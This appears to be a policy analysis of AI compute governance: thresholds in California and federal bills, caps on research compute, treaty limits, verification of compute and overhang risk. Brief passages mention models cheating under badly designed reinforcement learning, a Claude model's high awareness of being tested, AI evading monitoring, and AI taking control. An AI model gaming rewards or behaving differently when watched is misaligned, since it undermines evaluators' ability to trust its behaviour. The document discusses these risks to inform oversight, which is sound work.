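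The November report recommends state safety standards, independent testing throughout development and power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report also addresses who the law should cover. In reactions collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI, welcomed the idea that heavy R&D spending should make a company a large frontier developer regardless of its revenue. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project listed fixing the scope of existing state laws among the report's proposals.

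California legislators introduced AB 1 on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises the bill as a tougher SB 53 with a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, evaluators placed inside companies and stronger enforcement. He writes that its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories, which would answer much of Sacks's objection if the final text keeps that limit.

Congress could still override such a law. A draft called the Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody has formally introduced it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other federal proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would go further than a reporting threshold by requiring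 companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

### Other ways to choose who is covered

A revenue test is easy to apply, and developers know in advance whether they meet it. But a company can train powerful models with investors' money before it sells much. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, when its revenue was far below $500 million.

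Spending is a better guide than compute to what a developer is trying to build. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. California's SB 27, which would cap the share of compute used for AI research, has both spending and compute thresholds. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in twelve months and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The spending figure includes staff pay as well as compute.

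A yearly spending figure counts experiments, failed runs and post-training that no single model's total includes. It also makes the rules harder to avoid by dividing work among several models. The authorities would need accounting rules for companies such as Google, which uses its own chips and can choose what to charge its research teams for them.

But a spending threshold doesn't solve the problem of progress in algorithms. If chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the same budget buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year. A fixed spending threshold therefore becomes outdated faster than a fixed compute threshold, under which effective compute only triples each year. Inflation makes little difference at these rates.

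Tests of what a model can do are more closely tied than compute to the risks these laws are meant to control. Heim and Koessler agree that such tests can indicate risk better than compute, but say they are harder to carry out and come too late to serve as the first filter. A test may also miss an ability because the evaluators gave the model the wrong tools or too little time to reason. Somebody also has to decide which models below a compute threshold to test. EU law allows the Commission to designate these models individually, but this helps only if the Commission notices them.

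Kumar and Manning's relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a company would need to know how much compute its rivals had used. Rivals rarely publish this, so a developer might not know before training whether the law would apply. The threshold would also rise with the largest run, so the law would stop covering some models that are still dangerous. For example, if a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can help someone make a weapon, it would drop out of the regulated group when a competitor trained one with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, even though it could still help someone make a weapon.

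In SB 53's findings, as quoted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may require more legislation.

| Test | Can the developer know before training? | Can outsiders check? | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training compute | Usually | Roughly, from chips and cloud records | Efficient, distilled or heavily used models |
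| Revenue | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Companies that investors support |
| Spending | Usually | Yes, with agreed accounting rules | Cheap training based on others' work |
| Model abilities | No | Only with access to the model | Abilities the tests fail to reveal |
| Compute relative to the largest run | Only if rivals disclose theirs | Only if they know the largest run | Dangerous models behind the frontier |

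A law can use different criteria for different duties. A low compute threshold could require only a short notice to the regulator, while a high spending threshold could decide which companies must accept resident evaluators. Test results could determine the safeguards for each model. Setting the compute threshold too low would then do less harm, because a small developer that exceeded it would have few duties.

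## Caps on research compute and international agreements

Compute thresholds don't limit how powerful a model a developer can train, and export controls don't restrict American developers. In 2026, researchers, legislators and some AI companies began to propose limits meant to slow the leading developers, an idea they call pacing. Most of these proposals would cap research compute, so they depend on knowing how much of their compute developers use for research.

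### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic published figures for one week in July, when safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute and AI-driven research used about 12%. If R&D uses about two-thirds of Anthropic's total compute, which is consistent with its spending in the first half of 2026, safety work used about 4% of the total. EconoTimes reports that the company discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting the share that AI research agents may use, but did not cap its total compute.

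One week may not be typical, and outsiders can't yet check the figures. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down together.

Limits that cover only final training runs would miss most of a developer's R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about 12% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending in 2025 (90% interval 6% to 24%), excluding its Hailuo video models, and that OpenAI's share was similar. A company with a split like this could stop all its final runs and still use nearly nine-tenths of its R&D compute for experiments, then apply the results later.

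### A plan to publish the accounts, then cut research

Dean and Larsen want companies to first account reliably for their compute, then reduce the part used to make models more capable. A company would start by logging every job its chips run, with the type of chip, the number of chip-hours and the person or customer responsible. For research, the log would also identify the code, the data and any AI agents involved. For inference, it would record which model ran and whether the company planned to train on the output.

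The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classify each job, partly with AI and partly by hand. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments, data preparation, training, and running AI agents that help with any of these. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as no permitted work can greatly improve capabilities.

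Next, the company would publish the shares of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen want these disclosures to appear where false statements have legal consequences, first in the risk plans that SB 53 requires and later in financial reports. Each disclosure would include an estimated error rate and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects other than capabilities research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

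If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one that was mislabelled. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45% for any one disclosure but nearly 100% over a year of disclosures. These figures assume that the records have not been falsified and that the auditor can recognise capabilities work.

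With the accounts in place, the company would move chips from capabilities research to other uses. Dean and Larsen give this example:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
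| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The starting point resembles what Anthropic has disclosed, where 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to R&D, or about 6%, are outside capabilities work. After the change, the company could serve about two and a half times as many customers with the same chips. The extra revenue would make the cut easier to bear, but the company could also spend it on more chips.

### How much a cap would slow research

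Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI research) by a year. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

The formula that Tadepalli uses, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45, offers a partial check. If the example is rounded to a cut from 64% to 20%, the company keeps 0.31 of its former R&D compute. With the same amount of labour, its pace becomes:

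0.31^0.45 ≈ 0.59

A year's worth of progress at the old pace would then take about 20 months. With a 15% cap, the company would keep 0.23 of its R&D compute and 52% of its pace. The answer depends heavily on the exponent:

| Compute exponent | Pace after a cut from 64% to 20% | Time to make a year's former progress | Pace after a cut from 64% to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 89% | 13 months | 86% |
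| 0.45 | 59% | 20 months | 52% |
| 0.50 | 56% | 21 months | 48% |
| 0.70 | 44% | 27 months | 36% |

The top row of the table assumes that compute hardly matters to research, so a severe cap sets a developer back only a few weeks a year. The bottom row assumes that compute matters much more, and the same cap cuts the pace of research by more than half. Tadepalli argues that his account of Anthropic's acceleration supports rules that restrict R&D compute, because it attributes much of the acceleration to extra compute.

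Holding labour constant is also unrealistic, because AI agents do part of the research and the compute they use counts towards the cap. Suppose AI supplied half of a company's research labour and the company cut the agents' compute by the same proportion as its other compute. Labour would fall to 66% of its former level, and the pace would fall to 47%, compared with 59% if labour stayed constant. But if more productive agents raised effective labour to 2.6 times its former level, the company would return to its old pace with 31% of the compute.

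A cap on R&D's share of compute also lets R&D compute grow as the company buys chips. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in two years, or 4.1-fold a year. A company growing that fast would regain its original R&D compute after about ten months under a 20% cap and a year under a 15% cap. From then on it would have more R&D compute than before the cap, though still much less than without one. This fits Dean and Larsen's estimate of a one-year delay reasonably well. A cap in chip-hours would not loosen this way, but it would have to account for each new generation of chips.

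Even the stricter cap would leave enough compute to test almost any single idea. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 15% of that is 180,000. If the trend that Barnett found continues, the median new pretraining method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. However, a capped company could run fewer of these experiments at once, so it would have to choose them more carefully.

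### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would make a research cap law. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsor the bill, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Its thresholds are $1 billion of yearly frontier R&D spending and a model above 10^25 FLOP. Judging by MiniMax's 2025 accounts, the bill would not cover that company, but it would probably cover Anthropic, which spent about $4 billion that year on R&D compute alone.

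Lifland and colleagues, who advised the Secure AI Project on the bill, describe two main limits, both starting on 1 April 2027. One caps the percentage of a developer's compute that may go to frontier R&D, including training, experiments and AI agents. The other is a waiting period that begins whenever a developer changes the weights of a model above 10^25 FLOP. During that period the developer may continue training the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to substantially improve the developer's architectures or training methods.

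The waiting period would matter most once AI does nearly all the research. If a new model could build its successor in one month, a three-month wait would stretch each generation to four months, unless older models could do the work in the meantime. The same wait would make little difference if a generation took a year and people still did much of the work. The cap, by contrast, would slow research as soon as it took effect.

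The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the waiting period, which would largely determine its effect. A 50% cap would not have restricted OpenAI in 2025, when it used about half of its compute for R&D, but a 15% cap would have forced it to cut that share by more than two-thirds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in his own proposal for federal law.

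The maximum fine is also incomplete, because it depends on a percentage that has not been specified. For each day of each violation, it would be $1 million or that percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. Without the percentage, a violation lasting a year would carry a maximum fine of $365 million, about 1% of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its recent rate.

From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or require developers to use a minimum amount of compute for safety. Developers would also have to publish regular reports on how they allocate compute, what their models can do and how much employees think AI speeds up their work.

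Lifland and colleagues support the bill and think, quite optimistically, that it could gain about a year. Their main criticism is that both limits cover only models above 10^25 FLOP, so a developer could do its research with smaller ones. They believe algorithms already improve so fast that a new model below that threshold would beat the larger, older models a developer could use after waiting several months. This looks too pessimistic if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as is usually estimated. If the older model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train, as Nesov guesses for the Claude Opus 4 series, matching it with 10^25 would take about 21 months of progress. But distillation, better post-training or AI that speeds up research could shorten that considerably.

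They also fear that the bill will do too little and come too late. One member of the group expects an AI system to outperform the best human researchers by about May 2027, and the others expect this later that year. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature's session begins in earnest only on 4 January. The April start therefore leaves less than three months to pass the law.

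Developers would not need an independent party to check their compute figures until October 2028, a year and a half after the cap starts, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. Developers could choose how to count operations, which gives those with many kinds of chip more room to report a low share. Research that outside companies do with a developer's models would not count towards that developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues also consider the waiting period somewhat vague, and note that the bill has no criminal penalties.

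A broader argument against SB 27 is that it wouldn't slow companies in China. Leading American models are three to seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-year delay would be longer than their lead. Chinese companies might catch up by less than this comparison implies, because they also learn from American methods and, if the accusations are true, train on American models' outputs. But the bill's supporters can't assume that the whole delay would benefit safety.

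A percentage cap also favours companies with the most chips and customers. Under a 15% cap, OpenAI could have used about 255,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025 and SpaceXAI about 90,000. A newer developer with few customers would have to find other uses for most of its chips, leave them idle or sell them. The cap might also restrict safety research that makes models more useful, depending on how California defines frontier R&D.

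Much of SB 27's effect would depend on an agency that usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but expects "some very good objections" to its main provisions. A year ago he would not have endorsed such a bill, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with such state rules.

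Some California legislators want to go further, with a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). Legislators would not have to choose the right percentage for a moratorium, but they would have to define self-improvement at a time when AI already writes code and runs experiments for its developers.

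### Treaties with hard limits

Dean and Larsen think a one-year delay would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable. One plan they suggest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

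The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Stricter thresholds would apply to further training of existing models. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it at a declared site where inspectors could monitor it.

These limits are far stricter than any current law. The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and training Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about three times that much compute. A cluster of 16 H100s running at a third of peak speed would need almost six years to reach the limit. The cluster would cost only about $450,000 at Epoch AI's assumed average price, so the rule on clusters would affect many universities and ordinary companies.

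If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then in a little over four years developers could do with 10^24 FLOP what takes 10^26 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce, since a quarter of the innovations Barnett studied took negligible compute to develop. It would also require governments to stop scientists from pursuing and publishing certain ideas. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

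### What verification could show

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly all plans for slowing AI depend on verified accounts of compute. Even a rule that only requires safeguards needs them, because someone has to check that a developer isn't running models elsewhere with the safeguards off. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips they know about are doing what the developer reports, and that there are no other chips.

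A register of chips would help governments check compliance with a cap on compute. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could require them to report each sale and require owners to report each transfer. The register would show how much compute each owner holds, and therefore the most they could use for training, but not what they were using the chips for.

The register would also be incomplete at first. ChinaTalk's middle estimate is that smugglers have brought 452,000 H100-equivalents into China. At a third of peak speed, that many chips working together could perform 10^24 FLOP in under two hours and 10^26 in about eight days. Treaty members would have to find most of the chips already sold before they could rely on the register.

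Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and compare the count with the register. They could also compare a developer's logs with the power the site used and ask staff about particular jobs. Satellite images and permits would help them find large undeclared sites, but would be much less useful for finding small ones.

Chips could eventually provide some of the evidence that a country has kept within a limit. Engineers have proposed features that would confirm a chip's location or keep a tamper-resistant record of its work. Such records might let a country show this without revealing its code or data. The tens of millions of H100-equivalents already in use would still need other checks, and Ansari warns that the features may arrive too late to impose.

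Developers might evade any of these systems, and stricter limits give them more reason to try. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic accounts are robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to mislead the auditors. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a developer that reported using 15% on research might be using 21%. By the formula above, its research would run at 61% of the old pace instead of 52%, so the cap would still have most of its effect.

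Auditors also need to be able to tell the public what they found. When Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. A government that received only the conclusions of a rival country's auditors would have good reason to want more information.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

A limit on pretraining loss would cover both better algorithms and bigger training runs, while a limit on compute becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. In November 2026 Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks this is better than limiting compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration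 seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies' figures are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular danger, the measure misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the first problem fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same data.

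Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections to using loss as a limit, summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from a Japanese news site. First, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning (RL). Second, developers can change the measured loss by changing the training setup or the test format. Third, a limit on loss would push developers towards RL, which could be more dangerous.

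Older models illustrate the first objection. Kaplan compares loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
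| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The Claude models' losses can't be compared with the OpenAI models' losses, because each company measured loss on its own code.

The objection about RL is serious because developers could respond to the limit by moving their researchers and chips into RL. RL rewards a model for results, so a badly designed task can also teach the model to cheat. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

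Ivanov found that open models with equal loss improve about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%), which suggests how much progress a loss limit would leave untouched. If closed models behave similarly, freezing loss could at most halve the speed of progress. That is close to the effect of a 15% research cap in Tadepalli's formula, though both estimates are very uncertain. A limit would also give developers more reason to improve everything else, so the remaining progress could be faster than the 52% figure suggests.

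Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be worthwhile, provided a reasonable third party enforced it. But they find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough that post-training alone could turn them into AI researchers better than any human. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, building up an overhang that someone could later exploit or steal. They would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms too. To enforce that limit, auditors would again need to know how developers were using their research compute.

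## What a limit achieves when the requirement is unknown

Anyone who caps training compute has to choose a limit without knowing how much compute a dangerous system needs. The following model shows how the size of the cap, uncertainty about that requirement and the pace of algorithmic progress interact. Its numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

Suppose that some dangerous ability would take 10^27 FLOP of training with today's methods. This is a median, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true requirement is between 10^26 and 10^28. Better algorithms reduce it threefold each year. A cap is too high if a developer could reach the ability without exceeding it. After *t* years, the chance that a cap of C FLOP is too high is:

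Φ((log₁₀C − 27 + 0.48t) / s)

Here s is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude, 0.48 is the logarithm of 3, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For a new cap of 10^26 FLOP, the expression in brackets is −1, which gives 16%.

| Cap | Standard deviation | Too high now | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | 1 order of magnitude | 16% | 48% | 82% |
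| Lowered threefold a year | 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Fixed at 10^26 | 2 | 31% | 49% | 68% |
| Lowered threefold a year | 2 | 31% | 31% | 31% |

Doubling the standard deviation nearly doubles the chance that the cap is already too high. After four years, however, the fixed cap is more likely to still be low enough under the wider uncertainty, because very high requirements are also more likely.

How fast the required compute falls matters as much as where it starts. Published estimates of the time it takes to halve range from about 5 to 14 months. After two years, a fixed cap has a 31% chance of being too high at the slowest of these rates and a 67% chance at the fastest. If officials lowered the cap threefold a year but the requirement fell about 5.3-fold a year, the fastest rate, the chance would rise from 16% to 49% in four years.

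A cap of 10^26 FLOP on single training runs might not slow the leading companies. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26, even with no limits on its internal research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

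### Setting the cap too high or too low

If a cap is too high, a developer can legally build a dangerous system. Officials may discover their mistake only when a model shows the dangerous ability, and they can't recall a model whose weights someone has stolen or published. If the cap is too low, people lose useful products and research, and developers have more reason to evade it. But officials can raise the cap once tests show that models at the limit are harmless.

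In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) similarly would rather a cap count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They still prefer a definition narrow enough to leave companies compute for safety research and let the public keep using the models, although counting everything a company does would be simplest.

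How strict the cap should be depends on how bad the harm would be. Suppose that each tenfold tightening costs society one unit, and that the dangerous ability would do 20 units of harm if it appeared under the cap. The best cap, where a little more tightening would cost as much as it saves, is about 10^25 FLOP if the estimate of the requirement has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and about 5 × 10^23 FLOP if it has two. If the harm were only 3 units, the best cap would be about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP under the narrower uncertainty. Under the wider one, no cap would be worthwhile, since even the most useful tenfold tightening would avoid only 0.6 units of expected harm.

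Wide uncertainty is therefore a reason for a much stricter cap only if the possible harm is large compared with the cap's downsides. People who disagree about that ratio will disagree about the cap, even if they accept the same estimate of the requirement. A cap of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would also forbid training models like Moonshot's Kimi K2, which took about six times as much compute and is already available for anyone to download.

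### Limits that change with the evidence

Tests can make such a strict cap unnecessary for a while. Suppose developers have trained models with 10^26 FLOP using the best current methods, and thorough tests find no sign of the dangerous ability. In the model, the chance that a cap of 10^26 is already too high drops from 16% to zero. If the cap stays fixed, the chance climbs to 17% after a year, about where it started, and to 38% after two. If officials keep lowering the cap as fast as the requirement falls, the chance stays at zero. In practice the chance would be above zero, because tests miss things and developers can improve a model after testing it.

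*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a panel of experts regularly revise compute limits. The panel would lower the limit when a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. The paper advises against having test results trigger a pause directly, because tests can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also recommends a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The margin must also cover progress between reviews. At threefold annual progress, this requires a factor of 3 for yearly reviews and 1.3 for quarterly ones.

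In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to how companies divide their compute. They suggest that companies use at least 70% of it for outside customers and at least 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish. The government would measure the abilities of the best models, partly with private tests that are harder to game, and adjust these minimums if progress were too fast or too slow.

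In the long term, Lifland and colleagues would prefer to limit risk itself, with independent assessors deciding how much danger each company creates. Their example is a ceiling of 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below that ceiling would create a risk of about 11% over a year, so the ceiling would have to be set as carefully as any compute threshold. They acknowledge that risk estimates are subjective, which makes this system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

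A limit tied to ability is harder to game than one tied to pretraining loss. Kaplan argues, according to 机器之心, that a company can make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, whereas to score worse on tests of ability it would have to sell a worse product or deceive its auditors. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Of four recent Claude models that Anthropic compared, Fable 5.2 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour and the highest for awareness of being tested, so its good behaviour is harder to interpret.

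### When to act early

In the illustrative model, waiting two years before imposing the cap of 10^26 raises the chance that it is too high from 16% to 48%. Officials would then have to set the cap nine times lower to get the original level of protection. Companies would also have two more years to build products and research programmes that depend on larger training runs.

If the median requirement were 10^30 FLOP instead, there would be more time to learn. After four years, the chance that a cap of 10^26 FLOP was too high would still be under 2% if the standard deviation were one order of magnitude, but 15% if it were two. A high median is therefore a good reason to wait only if the estimate is fairly precise, and compute forecasts from the past few years have not been precise.

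Preparing early has fewer drawbacks than restricting early, because officials can train auditors, register chips and develop tests without stopping anyone's research. This work would still be useful if the requirement turned out to be high. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order a slowdown today with almost no preparation, but that preparing would make it more effective and reduce its downsides. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want governments to build the capacity for a pause now. They cite a forecast that leading companies could reach dangerous thresholds in 2027 or 2028.

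### The overhang objection

The main safety argument against a temporary limit is that progress could jump when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as how much more capable leading developers could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more training compute. Better chips and untried algorithms would accumulate during the limit. Developers could then use them all at once, leaving researchers little time to study each new level of ability before the next arrived.

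By this definition, some developers already have an overhang. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at a third of peak speed, these chips could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than a thirtieth of that.

A commenter on *against argument from overhang risk*, an essay drafted in 2023, estimated the jump after a three-year pause on the largest training runs. The commenter assumed that chips would get four times better every year, that algorithms would improve at least as fast, and that companies would double their spending annually. Multiplied together, these give a jump of about 33,000-fold. Recent rates of improvement give a much smaller number:

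| Assumptions for a three-year pause | Computation per dollar | Algorithms | Spending | Combined jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's figures | 64-fold | 64-fold | 8-fold | About 33,000-fold |
| Chips improve 49% a year and algorithms threefold | 3.3-fold | 27-fold | 8-fold | About 710-fold |
| Chips improve 25% a year, algorithms twofold, and spending stays flat | 2-fold | 8-fold | None | About 16-fold |

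Without a pause, effective compute would grow about 3,400-fold over the same three years if training compute kept growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Even with the middle set of assumptions, developers would resume from a lower point than they would otherwise have reached. But a 710-fold jump within a few months would be far more abrupt than anything in the recent history of AI.

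The essay argues that the last row is closer to what would happen. If the largest customers for AI chips can't use them for bigger models, manufacturers will invest less in new designs and factories. Less money will go to research, and fewer people will enter the field. Much of this work has to happen in sequence, so developers couldn't catch up on all of it as soon as the pause ended.

Several commenters replied that this describes a pause on almost all AI work, which is less realistic than a limit on the largest runs. They argued that people would keep buying chips to run existing models and researchers would keep improving algorithms. This reply is stronger now than in 2023. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to run models, and a cap on research compute would encourage companies to serve more customers and buy more chips with the revenue.

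Whether a pause helps also depends on how quickly developers could use up the overhang afterwards. In the essay's example, the last stage before superintelligence would take two years without a pause, but six months after a three-year pause. Safety researchers would lose 18 months of work with nearly superintelligent models and gain three years of work with weaker ones. That trade is worthwhile only if they can learn enough from the weaker models. According to the essay, developers probably could not use up a large overhang in much less than a year, so researchers would probably lose less than 18 months with the stronger models.

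Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for historical cases in which a technology jumped ahead after a pause and found none. A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper even if AI development pauses.

OpenAI may provide a partial test. If gw is right about the backlog in its pretraining, the company effectively ended a two-year pause in 2026. By the rough scaling-law calculation earlier, its loss should have fallen by about 0.12 a year during the pause. It fell by only about 0.022 a year, leaving the company about 0.20 behind after two years. Since February 2026 loss has fallen by 0.156 a year, which would have recovered about 0.03 of the shortfall by November. That looks more like a return to the normal rate of progress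 than a jump to where the company would have been without the pause. However, the comparison depends on that rough calculation, and OpenAI kept improving its models by other means during the whole period.

Racing ahead doesn't rule out sudden jumps either. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* points out that when a training run ends, the chips are free to run the finished model. If 25,000 H100s trained a model with 450 billion active parameters and then ran it at a tenth of their peak speed, they would generate nearly 3 million tokens a second, enough for about 55,000 copies working at 50 tokens a second each.

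Governments can also make an overhang less dangerous by lifting a limit in stages. In Dean and Larsen's example, ending their cap all at once would raise the share of compute for capabilities research from 19% to 64%, or about 3.4-fold. Research would then go about 1.7 times as fast, according to the formula Tadepalli uses. Raising the cap by ten percentage points every six months would spread the change over more than two years.

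The benefit of a delay depends on what people do with it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that AI control needs time more than chips, energy or money. But Anthropic's safety work used only about 6% of its research compute in the week it reported. If that share held during a slowdown, most of the extra time would go to other kinds of research. A limit that also moved compute and staff into safety would achieve more with the same delay.

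### How long a limit can last

Algorithms may eventually improve so much that someone could train a dangerous system on chips that inspectors don't know about. This matters most for long agreements. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the full scenario, everyone also publishes their AI research, and dozens of companies are allowed to catch up with the frontier.

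Anthropic's disclosure about training compute led the commenter backslashN to question this plan. Publishing better algorithms is safe only if inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN wrote that if frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous, or may already be. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumes and that the pause therefore could not last as long.

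Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities take. He guesses that Anthropic trained Fable 5.0 with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. A developer with those methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2.

A short formula turns this disagreement into years:

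years a limit lasts = ln(R/H) / ln(g)

R is the compute a dangerous system requires today, H is the compute a hidden project could use in a year, and g is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. One H100 running at a third of its peak speed performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year.

| Hidden H100s | Power | 10^27 needed, falling threefold a year | 10^27 needed, falling 1.5-fold | 10^26 needed, falling threefold | 10^26 needed, falling 1.5-fold |
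|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | 7.9 years | 21 years | 5.8 years | 16 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 4.1 years | 11 years | 2.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 2.1 years | 5.6 years | Already possible | Already possible |

If better algorithms cut the compute requirement threefold each year, it falls 59,000-fold in ten years. A system that takes 10^27 FLOP today would then take 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about five weeks. No plausible inspection system could find every group of 16 chips, so a ten-year limit can't depend on monitoring compute alone if algorithms keep improving at that rate.

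The slower rate may be more realistic for a hidden project, because some innovations help large training runs far more than small ones. Experiments with small models found gains of at most 1.5-fold a year, although those models were far smaller than the ones a covert project would train. Even at that rate, after a decade about 1,650 hidden H100s could train in one year a system that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today.

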